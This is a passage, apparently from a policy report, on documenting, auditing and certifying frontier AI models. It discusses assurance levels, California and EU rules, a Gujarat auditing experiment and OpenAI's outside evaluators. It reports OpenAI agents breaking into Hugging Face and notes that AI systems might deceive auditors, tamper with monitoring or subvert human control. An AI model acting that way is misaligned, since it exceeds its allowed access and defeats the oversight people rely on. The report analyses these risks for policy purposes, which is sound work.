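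Safeguards can change after publication too. Simula reports that Anthropic added a measure to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that reduces performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. This is probably the policy that Willison (2026) criticised on 10 June, when Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company backed down after researchers objected. Someone who tested either model while the policy was in effect might have recorded a score that was too low. Dated versions of the documentation would let testers check whether the policy applied when they ran their tests.

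Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. Readers could not see this in the history of a single card, because the change happened between models. They would have to compare the cards of successive models, which is much easier if every card covers the same questions.

Outsiders already keep partial histories of this documentation. ConductAtlas (2026) saves dated copies of web pages with a digest of each. In August 2026 it detected a change to the page for OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, but only in the header and a list of related articles. In September it recorded that several system cards had disappeared from OpenAI's list of safety documents and that a "Load more" button had appeared. The cards may well have just moved behind the button. Trackers like this can prove that a page changed but can't show why, and they miss any change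 that a company reverses before the next copy is saved.

### The developer's website or an outside repository

If developers deposited every version of a card in an outside repository, the card's history would be complete. The repository would give each deposit a digest, a version number, a date and a permanent address. To correct a mistake, the developer would deposit a new version with a short explanation, and the old version would stay readable. arXiv has handled scientific papers in a similar way for decades. A card takes up a few megabytes, so cost is hardly an obstacle.

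Publishing on the developer's own website is still useful because customers look there first and the American laws require it. The developer can also remove a dangerous detail from its site within minutes. However, it can remove embarrassing details just as quickly, and the whole site may disappear if the company fails. The simplest arrangement is to use both, with the website linking to a numbered version in the repository. For dangerous details, the repository would need an emergency procedure that hides the passage from the public but leaves a dated notice and keeps a sealed copy.

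A repository could also make information easier to find. For the six companies that did not report on themselves, Wan and colleagues searched the public documents by hand and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that they had found on eight. Ordinary customers would probably overlook more than these specialists did.

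The publisher can be independent even if the developer writes every word. Companies listed on American stock exchanges write their own annual reports, but they file them in EDGAR, a public database that the Securities and Exchange Commission runs. The Commission sets the form and the deadline and keeps the filings, and a company that lies in one can face legal action. A national library or a regulator could run a similar database for AI models. The library or regulator could reject forms with blank answers and check the filings against a register of models to find any that lack a model card. New York's DIGIT could perhaps use its power over publication to require developers to file their documentation in such a database.

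A repository of this kind can record when a test result was added, but it can't establish whether the result is correct. California and New York forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. An honest mistake could therefore stay in the repository. Findings from outside evaluators are a better remedy, if the evaluators have the right to publish them and the repository links them to the card. The EU code already lets outside evaluators send details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office.

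### What to withhold

Some details should stay out of public documents. A good test for biological danger may contain questions whose answers would help somebody make a weapon. A precise description of a filter helps people get around it. If test questions become public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score better without being more capable. Developers also have ordinary trade secrets, such as more efficient training methods.

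A developer can usually protect these details without hiding the result. It can publish the number of questions, the model's score, the score of human experts and the margin of error while keeping the questions secret. It can say that attackers got past a filter in 3% of attempts without explaining how.

The American rules list sensible grounds for redaction, but the developer decides which redactions are necessary, and no official automatically receives the missing text. Almost any detail of a company's testing could pass for a trade secret. The EU's approach is better in this respect, because the AI Office can check whether the public summary fairly reflects the full report. But an office with full reports on every dangerous model will attract spies, so it needs much better security than most regulators have.

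If officials receive no copy, the developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full version alongside the redacted one. If a court later ordered the developer to produce the full version, everyone could check that it was the document the company had at launch. The developer would have to keep the full version for as long as anyone could sue over the model, which may well be longer than the five years that California and New York require.

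## Certifying safety

A hospital's staff can read an honest and complete system card and still not know whether the model is safe enough for their patients. Few hospitals employ anyone who could judge that. A certificate would let the hospital rely on a body that employs people who can.

Anyone who wants to certify frontier models has to decide what a certificate covers, which standard to apply, how much the certifier gets to see, how long a certificate lasts, and whether a developer needs one before release. Existing laws and proposals all differ on these points.

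### What to certify, and for how long

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because a finding about one product can be correct and still mislead. The company's best-known chatbot may be well controlled while staff use an internal model with far broader permissions. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help someone who spreads the request over several. A public service may have excellent protections while its model weights sit on a poorly secured server. The models behind the Hugging Face intrusion were running in an internal test, so a certificate for OpenAI's public products would not have covered them.

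But a certificate for the company alone would not be enough for the hospital, because a careful company can release a bad model and the hospital wants to know about the version it is buying. The sensible approach is probably to audit the company and also certify each system it releases, with each certificate tied to that system's manifest.

The standard could be the law, the developer's own safety framework or something an outside body has written. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards. They mostly require a company to have a safety policy, which need not be demanding. The hospital would therefore learn very little about the model from a certificate of legal compliance.

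Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changed significantly, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it. Auditors would check matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review each release or serious incident as it happened, and leave the settings of the live service to automatic monitoring. There is no agreement yet on how much a model's abilities must change to trigger a new review. A certificate should probably also have a fixed expiry date, because people can discover new ways to misuse a model even when it hasn't changed.

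A certificate could be voluntary, required by buyers, or required by law before release. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments begin by requiring audits for the AI they buy themselves, especially for health and defence. This would not affect developers that sell nothing to governments. A legal ban on uncertified releases would cover everyone who releases a model, but it would also make a refusal extremely expensive for the developer, creating a strong incentive to pressure the certifier.

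### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. The levels are meant to distinguish between auditors who both write "we found no serious problems" after very different amounts of work. A level does not grade the company, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

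| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system through its programming interface, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
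| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals; safety documents, decision records, samples of logs, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in places the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
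| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to its commitments, even if it has been trying to cheat | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

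At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. They can run their own private tests and spot glaring gaps between a policy and the documents meant to implement it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an exercise this light would not count as an audit in some other industries. It is still better than nothing, because the tests are not the company's own. When the paper appeared in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached.

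AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers get, and ask staff in different departments how decisions are really made. These checks are good at catching sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but less good at catching a company that lies selectively. Suppose a developer has run 100 internal tests and misreported five. An auditor who repeats 20 at random has a 32% chance of missing all five. Sampling from the list of tests also won't reveal a model the auditor doesn't know about.

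At AAL-3, everything the company does is open to inspection, including major decisions as managers make them. Brundage and colleagues don't expect this to satisfy somebody who believes the company would take any opportunity to cheat, so they include AAL-4, an idea they borrow from arms control. They suggest that the United States and China might one day need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

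Many of the people who wrote the paper work for organizations that test, audit or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. But they are candid about the weaknesses of these audits. A company that advertised an AAL-1 audit as proof of honesty would contradict the people who defined that level.

### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, both only if significant investment began soon. They called both dates uncertain and gave three main reasons why the work is hard.

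The auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry the weights out of a data centre on a memory stick, and either may leave no trace in the documents the auditor reads. Hidden training runs are easier to look for because they need a lot of computation, but the auditor would still have to account for nearly all of the company's computing capacity. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the auditor accounted for 95% of that, the remaining 5%, about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be enough to train a model above the European threshold. If the company had ten times as many chips, the auditor would have to account for about 99.7% to rule out such a model.

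The auditor also has to keep monitoring the system, since it can change after an inspection. A low-tech solution is to place auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. A more technical one is a data diode, a device that lets information flow in only one direction. It could continuously send out confirmation that a data centre is still running an approved model, without letting outsiders send commands in.

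The third problem is that the information an auditor most needs is often what the company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware can help, but Brundage and colleagues report that the early trials of mutually confidential testing used only small models that were not in commercial use. They also propose letting companies divide secrets among auditors and vet each auditor's background. This is slow and doesn't scale well, but it needs no new technology.

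The AI system itself may eventually have a motive to deceive the auditor too. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before systems could plan sophisticated ways of undermining an audit. That left little time to prepare, because the auditing profession hardly exists.

### Approval from the planning stage onwards

An audit usually examines something that a company has already built. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a federal regulator approve frontier models in stages, starting before training. The model is the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer could not pass from one phase to the next without the regulator's agreement:

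1. While planning a model, the developer reports how much computation it intends to use. Most plans below 10²⁶ FLOP need no further approval.
2. Before training, the developer applies for authorization. It describes the design, the data and the timetable, predicts how well the model will perform at various checkpoints, and explains its safety measures and the security of its data centres. A board of officials and outside experts checks the application.
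3. During training, officials compare the model's actual performance with the predictions. Meanwhile, the two sides write a list of requirements for release and a plan of experiments to test each one.
4. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and argues that the results satisfy the list. Officials watch some of the experiments, repeat others and decide whether to approve the model.
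5. After release, the developer has to keep to the conditions in the certificate, which say how it may deploy the model and how it must protect it.

The predictions required in the second phase would give developers a good reason to forecast honestly and to get better at it. A developer that overestimates its model's abilities has to pay for security it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them may have its training run paused when the model does better than expected. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly.

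The tests must also be chosen before anyone knows the results, as they had to be in the later heart trials. Officials would not tell the developer which experiments they planned to repeat, so faking any of them would be risky.

*Certified Safe* covers the model itself but not the systems that people build on it. This gap is smaller than it sounds, because the certificate would restrict how the developer may deploy the model, and those restrictions could include its filters. Internal use is more worrying because the plan, like the company-wide audit, depends on somebody noticing if a developer quietly uses an unapproved model in-house. *Certified Safe* lists this among the main difficulties.

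The timetable may also be out of date. The plan saves time by having the two sides write the requirements while the model trains, which it assumes will take several months. But the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. If officials and engineers needed three months to agree on the requirements, the model would be finished about two months before they were.

The most serious difficulty is deciding what to put on the list of requirements. Aviation rules are very specific. One requires an aircraft with two engines to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at each point of its take-off path above 400 feet. Another requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA added 32 special conditions to the ordinary rules for the Airbus A380, which was unusual in many ways. *Certified Safe* says that the requirements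 for AI should be equally specific, that each should have reliable tests, and that meeting all of them should be enough to establish that a model is ready for release. It describes almost everything else about a certification system, but does not propose the requirements themselves.

### California's optional verifiers

California has chosen a much lighter approach. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending an organization that misrepresents its work, has a conflict of interest or has cybersecurity lapses. The law sets no deadline for the first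 designation.

Designation is a form of accreditation, as this report uses the term. Under the Act's explicit terms, it is not a state recommendation or endorsement of any AI system or model. A company would mislead its customers if it wrote "approved by California" on its website because a designated organization had audited its model.

The Act states that it does not require anyone to hire one of these organizations, or to have an audit at all, as a condition of developing or deploying a model in the state. A developer that expects a bad audit result can therefore choose not to seek one.

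The Act also leaves the choice of tests largely to the applicants. Each organization proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency considers whether they demonstrate enough expertise. Two designated organizations could therefore test the same model differently and reach different conclusions, even if neither made a mistake. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups may narrow the differences, but the Act does not require them to settle on a single standard.

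The public also learns little. Each designated organization reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance and any relevant changes in its funding. The report does not have to list the models the organization examined or include its findings.

The most important provision may be the one about lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore show the jury that it commissioned an audit, but the jury can still decide that it was careless. The injured person could also use the audit report as evidence if it warned about what went wrong. Because the provision refers to the standard and not the auditor, an audit by a body without a designation might count too. However, it is hard to see how any audit could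 qualify until the agency has identified some standards.

Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given developers far more protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version provided immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes another early version, in which the court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. In both versions, private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified the models. Companies would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient body, because a certificate would have protected them from some very large claims.

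A later version would have set up a state commission to write the standards. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the commission would have written two sets, one for meeting California's legal requirements and a more demanding one for systems that substantially exceeded them. The two levels would have given customers a simple way to compare models. The legislature dropped both the commission and the legal protection.

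Without these incentives, developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit. The legislature was probably right to refuse immunity when nobody knew how good the certificates would be. But the law now relies on developers wanting to satisfy customers and insurers, or hoping that a certificate will impress a jury.

### A register of auditors

The governor signed a companion law on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out its final text, under which California will keep a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it checks the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This would probably include checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires, but might not include the work of a laboratory that only tests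 whether a model can write malicious software.

To register, an auditor only has to supply its name and contact details, the California laws under which it works, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures. There is no examination, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. California will have one list that auditors must join and a separate designation that they may apply for, and customers could easily confuse the two.

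The rules on auditors' conduct are more substantial. Auditors may not assess anything they helped to design or operate. They may not assign anyone who, in the preceding 12 months, was an employee of the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody may look for a job at the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature removed that rule, so an auditor could start negotiating a job there within days of signing a favourable report.

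The report must describe the scope, results and supporting evidence, and suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate. It must also describe what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in access. This is a good requirement because it makes it much harder to pass off a brief test as a thorough audit. Unfortunately, the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require either to publish it or send it to the state. A customer who wants to see the limitations has to ask the company.

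Under AB 1405, auditors have to keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years, twice as long as California requires developers to keep the redacted parts of their transparency reports. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of some of the rules in AB 1405, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The profession's rules are stricter in some respects, but they were written mainly for financial statements.

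### Compulsory audits and government review

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory from 2028 under SB 315. But having to undergo an audit is different from having to pass one, so the law's value will depend on what happens after a bad report. It will also depend on whether there are enough competent auditors by then. Brundage and colleagues warn that requiring more audits than good auditors can perform would probably lead to corner-cutting.

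Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's answers do not settle whether it is complying with the law. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It may appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

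These are strong powers, and a private auditor with a contract has nothing like them. But the Commission uses them case by case, and a developer does not need its approval before release. The hospital cannot treat the absence of an evaluation as a certificate, because the model may be safe or may just not have attracted the Commission's attention.

In the United States, the executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days. That would be enough for a shorter AAL-1 audit, but not for AAL-2, which takes months. Officials could learn more in 30 days than private auditors, because they may know more about such things as which attacks foreign governments are attempting. They still could not learn much about how the company makes its decisions. Because access is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can refuse it.

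The American AI Security Act, proposed in November 2026, would assign review to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects classified government networks. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

This rule protects companies from officials who are slow or want to block a release without giving a reason. American drug law once worked similarly. As *Certified Safe* explains, a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. She kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Since Congress changed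 the law in 1962, new drugs have needed the agency's explicit approval.

Kelsey's success depended on her unusual stubbornness. A less experienced reviewer of AI models, or one who received several models in the same month, might let the deadline pass. The model would then go on sale, and the public might reasonably assume that the NSA had found nothing wrong with it. If Congress wants to keep the rule, it should at least require the agency to announce whether it completed each review. Congress should also say whether the agency can pause the deadline when a developer sends incomplete information, because otherwise the developer could benefit from its own delays.

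### Public or private certifiers

The dispute over who should certify safety is partly about the number of laboratories to assess. In June 2026, advocates of government assessment argued that there are only about five, so the government could assess them faster and more independently than private auditors.

Supporters of government testing seem to be right that it could start sooner, at least for the next few years. California's criteria for designation are not due until 2028, and its register of auditors does not open until 2029. The United States and Britain already have government testers, some of whom have worked with frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also begin with government examiners.

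Congress could also easily afford the audits. Suppose each of five laboratories releases four models a year and every release gets an AAL-1 audit. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, those 20 audits would cost between $6 million and $12 million. One AAL-2 audit of each laboratory would add at least $5 million. The total of $11 million to $17 million is more than the American testing centre's $10 million budget, but a small fraction of what developers spend on training one frontier model. Finding staff would be harder, because the government would be competing for them with the companies it was assessing.

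The argument about independence is weaker. Government testers don't depend on developers for their income, which is an advantage over auditors whom developers choose and pay. But they do depend on politicians, and the American centre has already stopped publishing its safety reports. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computer systems and might find a model's hacking abilities useful. Even if it is excellent at judging how dangerous those abilities are, it could be a poor choice to decide alone what the public hears about them.

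A public certifier can also become dependent on a company. *Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the time of writing, despite more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes crashes abroad, such as those of two FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX planes, which killed 346 people in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. Investigators found that the agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and had not fully understood the software that caused the crashes. If aviation officials with decades of experience could fall behind the engineers they supervised, AI officials could too.

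Other countries may not accept a government's certificate either. A European hospital might hesitate to rely on the NSA, and an American one would be unlikely to rely on a Chinese ministry. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors under an oversight body that several governments recognize. Such a body could also pay more than government salaries. It doesn't exist yet, and governments would have to agree on who runs it.

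The case for government testing is strong for dangerous abilities such as hacking and weapons design, because the tests may need classified knowledge and a mistake could be catastrophic. Officials have less reason to check a developer's other promises, such as following its release procedure, which a competent private auditor could check. In either case, outsiders need to know what the examiner checked and found, but on present evidence they can't count on the American government to tell them.

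### Whether standards are premature

An auditor can't certify anything without a standard, and some companies argue that it is too early to have one. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, raised concerns about AB 1405. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the association thought that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly. By August it opposed the bill, in a letter titled *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

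The complaint about cost is not very convincing for frontier developers. Even a $600,000 audit would cost a company at New York's $500 million threshold only 0.12% of its annual revenue. The complaint is more convincing for small software firms, because AB 1405 applies to audits of any AI system, not just frontier models. But AB 1405 regulates only auditors, so a small firm will have to pay for an audit only if another law or a customer requires one.

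The objection about timing is stronger. Brundage and colleagues want audits as soon as possible, but admit that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. They also say that if regulators fix the criteria too early, developers could optimize their models for whatever the test measures, and a standard that takes years to revise could soon lag behind models that change within months. The limits of the tests make these problems worse.

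However, an auditor can check a good deal without knowing how safe a model needs to be. The auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests it described, whether someone else gets the same results by repeating them, and whether managers released the model after it failed a test they had promised to respect. These are factual questions, and a company with nothing to hide should not mind an outsider looking into them. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits mostly deal with questions of this kind.

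The objection is much stronger against a certificate that simply calls a model safe. Aviation officials can require a 1.2% climb because engineers know a lot about what happens to aircraft that climb less steeply. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or how often a model may deceive its user. *Certified Safe* accepts that early requirements would have to rely more on general principles, with precise rules following as regulators gained experience. That seems reasonable, but it would give regulators a lot of discretion, and developers would have to trust them to use it fairly.

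For now, an accurate certificate would be narrow. It could state that a named auditor spent six weeks on an AAL-1 audit of the system identified by a particular manifest, found no evidence that the system could carry out certain attacks, and confirmed that the company had completed the tests in its own framework. It would also list what the auditor could not examine. The hospital would still have to decide whether that was enough for its patients.

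## Choosing and paying the evaluator

The hospital also has to know who chose the auditor named on the certificate and who paid for the work. Developers and evaluators both like the word "independent", but it can mean anything from owning no shares in the developer to never having dealt with it. Six narrower questions are easier to check:

1. Who appoints the evaluator? A developer with a choice will be tempted to avoid whoever found the most problems last time.
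2. Who pays, and how? Free use of an expensive model is worth money too.
3. Who sets the scope? An honest evaluator can still spend months on the wrong question.
4. Who controls access to models, documents and staff, and for how long?
5. Who decides what the evaluator may publish, and when?
6. Who can end the contract, or decline to renew it?

The answers to most of these questions should be in the contract, so a developer could publish them without revealing anything about its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester who signed it would need OpenAI's permission to publish them.

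### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of changing these arrangements comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. Private firms visited the plants in the experiment three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to both the plants and the state regulator.

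Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Plants that reported a payment spent about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

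The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
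- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of these readings were only just below it. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system also reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower, on average, than the engineers who repeated their measurements. The reform closed between 50% and 70% of that gap.

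About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, which could include ordering a plant's electricity cut off, for plants far above the limit.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully under the reformed system, so the reform can't have worked only by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

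Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not how much random assignment, central payment or any other part contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but it does not come from the randomised comparison.

They also argue that the parts depend on each other. With a higher fee but no repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the fee and also take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid the old price, their fees would not have covered the cost of the work.

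Under the old rules, auditors were certified and rotated, and they could be struck off, but most of their audits were still close to useless to the regulator. A list of state-designated AI auditors may be equally ineffective if developers choose and pay whoever they like from it.

### A market with few clients and few auditors

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and frontier AI differs from the textile industry in several relevant ways. In the second year of the experiment, 34 firms audited hundreds of plants. There are only about five leading AI laboratories, and few organisations can assess them. One of the best known is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026).

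Random checks deter cheating less in a small market, where each evaluator writes few reports. Suppose an inspector repeats a random fifth of all audits. In Gujarat, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports, it would have a 3.5% chance (0.8^15) of escaping every check. An AI evaluator that wrote four dishonest reports a year would have a 41% chance of escaping. The inspector would therefore have to repeat most AI assessments. At the previous section's prices, that is affordable for the most basic audits.

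Random assignment is also weaker with few evaluators. If only three are qualified, each will evaluate the same developer again within months. The developer could no longer drop a critical evaluator, but it could still reward a friendly one with, for example, free computing or an early look at its next model.

The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to copy. Two engineers measuring the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a large difference suggests that somebody cheated or made a mistake. But honest AI evaluators can get very different results from the same model because one thought of a better way to draw out a dangerous ability. If evaluators were paid more for agreeing with each other, an evaluator who found a danger that everyone else had missed would earn less.

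Finally, the plants probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on the audits. Honest reports about AI models will have less effect if nobody has the power or the will to act on them. Even so, AI evaluators are unlikely to be immune to the incentives that changed how the same audit firms behaved in Gujarat.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In August 2026 METR published a report on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Two METR employees worked on it with a researcher from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

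The team had to review more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents in that time, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An AI model did most of the reading, even though it came from the same family as the attackers. The reading used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR said it took no payment for the work.

OpenAI therefore chose the investigator, controlled access to its records and offices, and covered the largest known expense, $400,000 in credits. The credits are less of a concern than they may seem, because METR could use them only for the investigation and was no richer afterwards. METR had also raised commitments of about $71 million in the preceding six months and could probably have bought the credits itself, but paying $400,000 to the company it was investigating would hardly have been better. The only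 way to avoid the problem would have been to use an outside computing provider running another company's model, which would have required OpenAI to let its internal records leave the company.

METR probably depends on OpenAI more for access than for money. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that free computing and work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR says it otherwise takes no payment from these companies or their employees and chooses its own research methods. The disclosure is admirably frank, but it also shows that an evaluator can refuse every fee and still depend on AI companies for computing and access to their models.

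Lack of time seems to have affected the investigation more than the credits did. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. He said the AI's analysis often missed important details or was wrong and overconfident. With more weeks on site or more people, the team could have read more of the messages itself.

Other evaluators also get too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help with biological weapons, agreed to assess GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed why. In Gujarat, plants pushed the price of audits down until auditors skipped measurements. A developer that gives evaluators too little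 time can cause much the same problem, even if it doesn't pay them less.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations that will work with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each one's role, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

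| Assessor | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, using selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information if OpenAI requests them |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons and findings as the work progresses, although its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
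| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring system in a second assessment | Reports under OpenAI's general rules on publication and disclosure periods |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training, to find gaps | Reports under the same general rules |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will ask whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke it to try, whether it has already tried during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect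 its conclusions.

The terms on staff interviews are more restrictive. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This improves on the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025. Those required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treated their own work on an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but evaluators had no stated right to explain what the company had removed.

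OpenAI selected the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and decide which experiments to try, subject to the agreed access and resources. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, the announcement acknowledges in a footnote that this arrangement is narrower than METR's proposal from October. METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including access to the training code.

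Goodfire's role is so different that calling it an assessor is confusing. It will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. This may well make the models safer, but a hospital shouldn't count Goodfire's work as a fourth independent opinion.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, also give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable if a report describes a security hole that somebody could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding that the company broke a promise, since the public gains nothing from hearing about that later.

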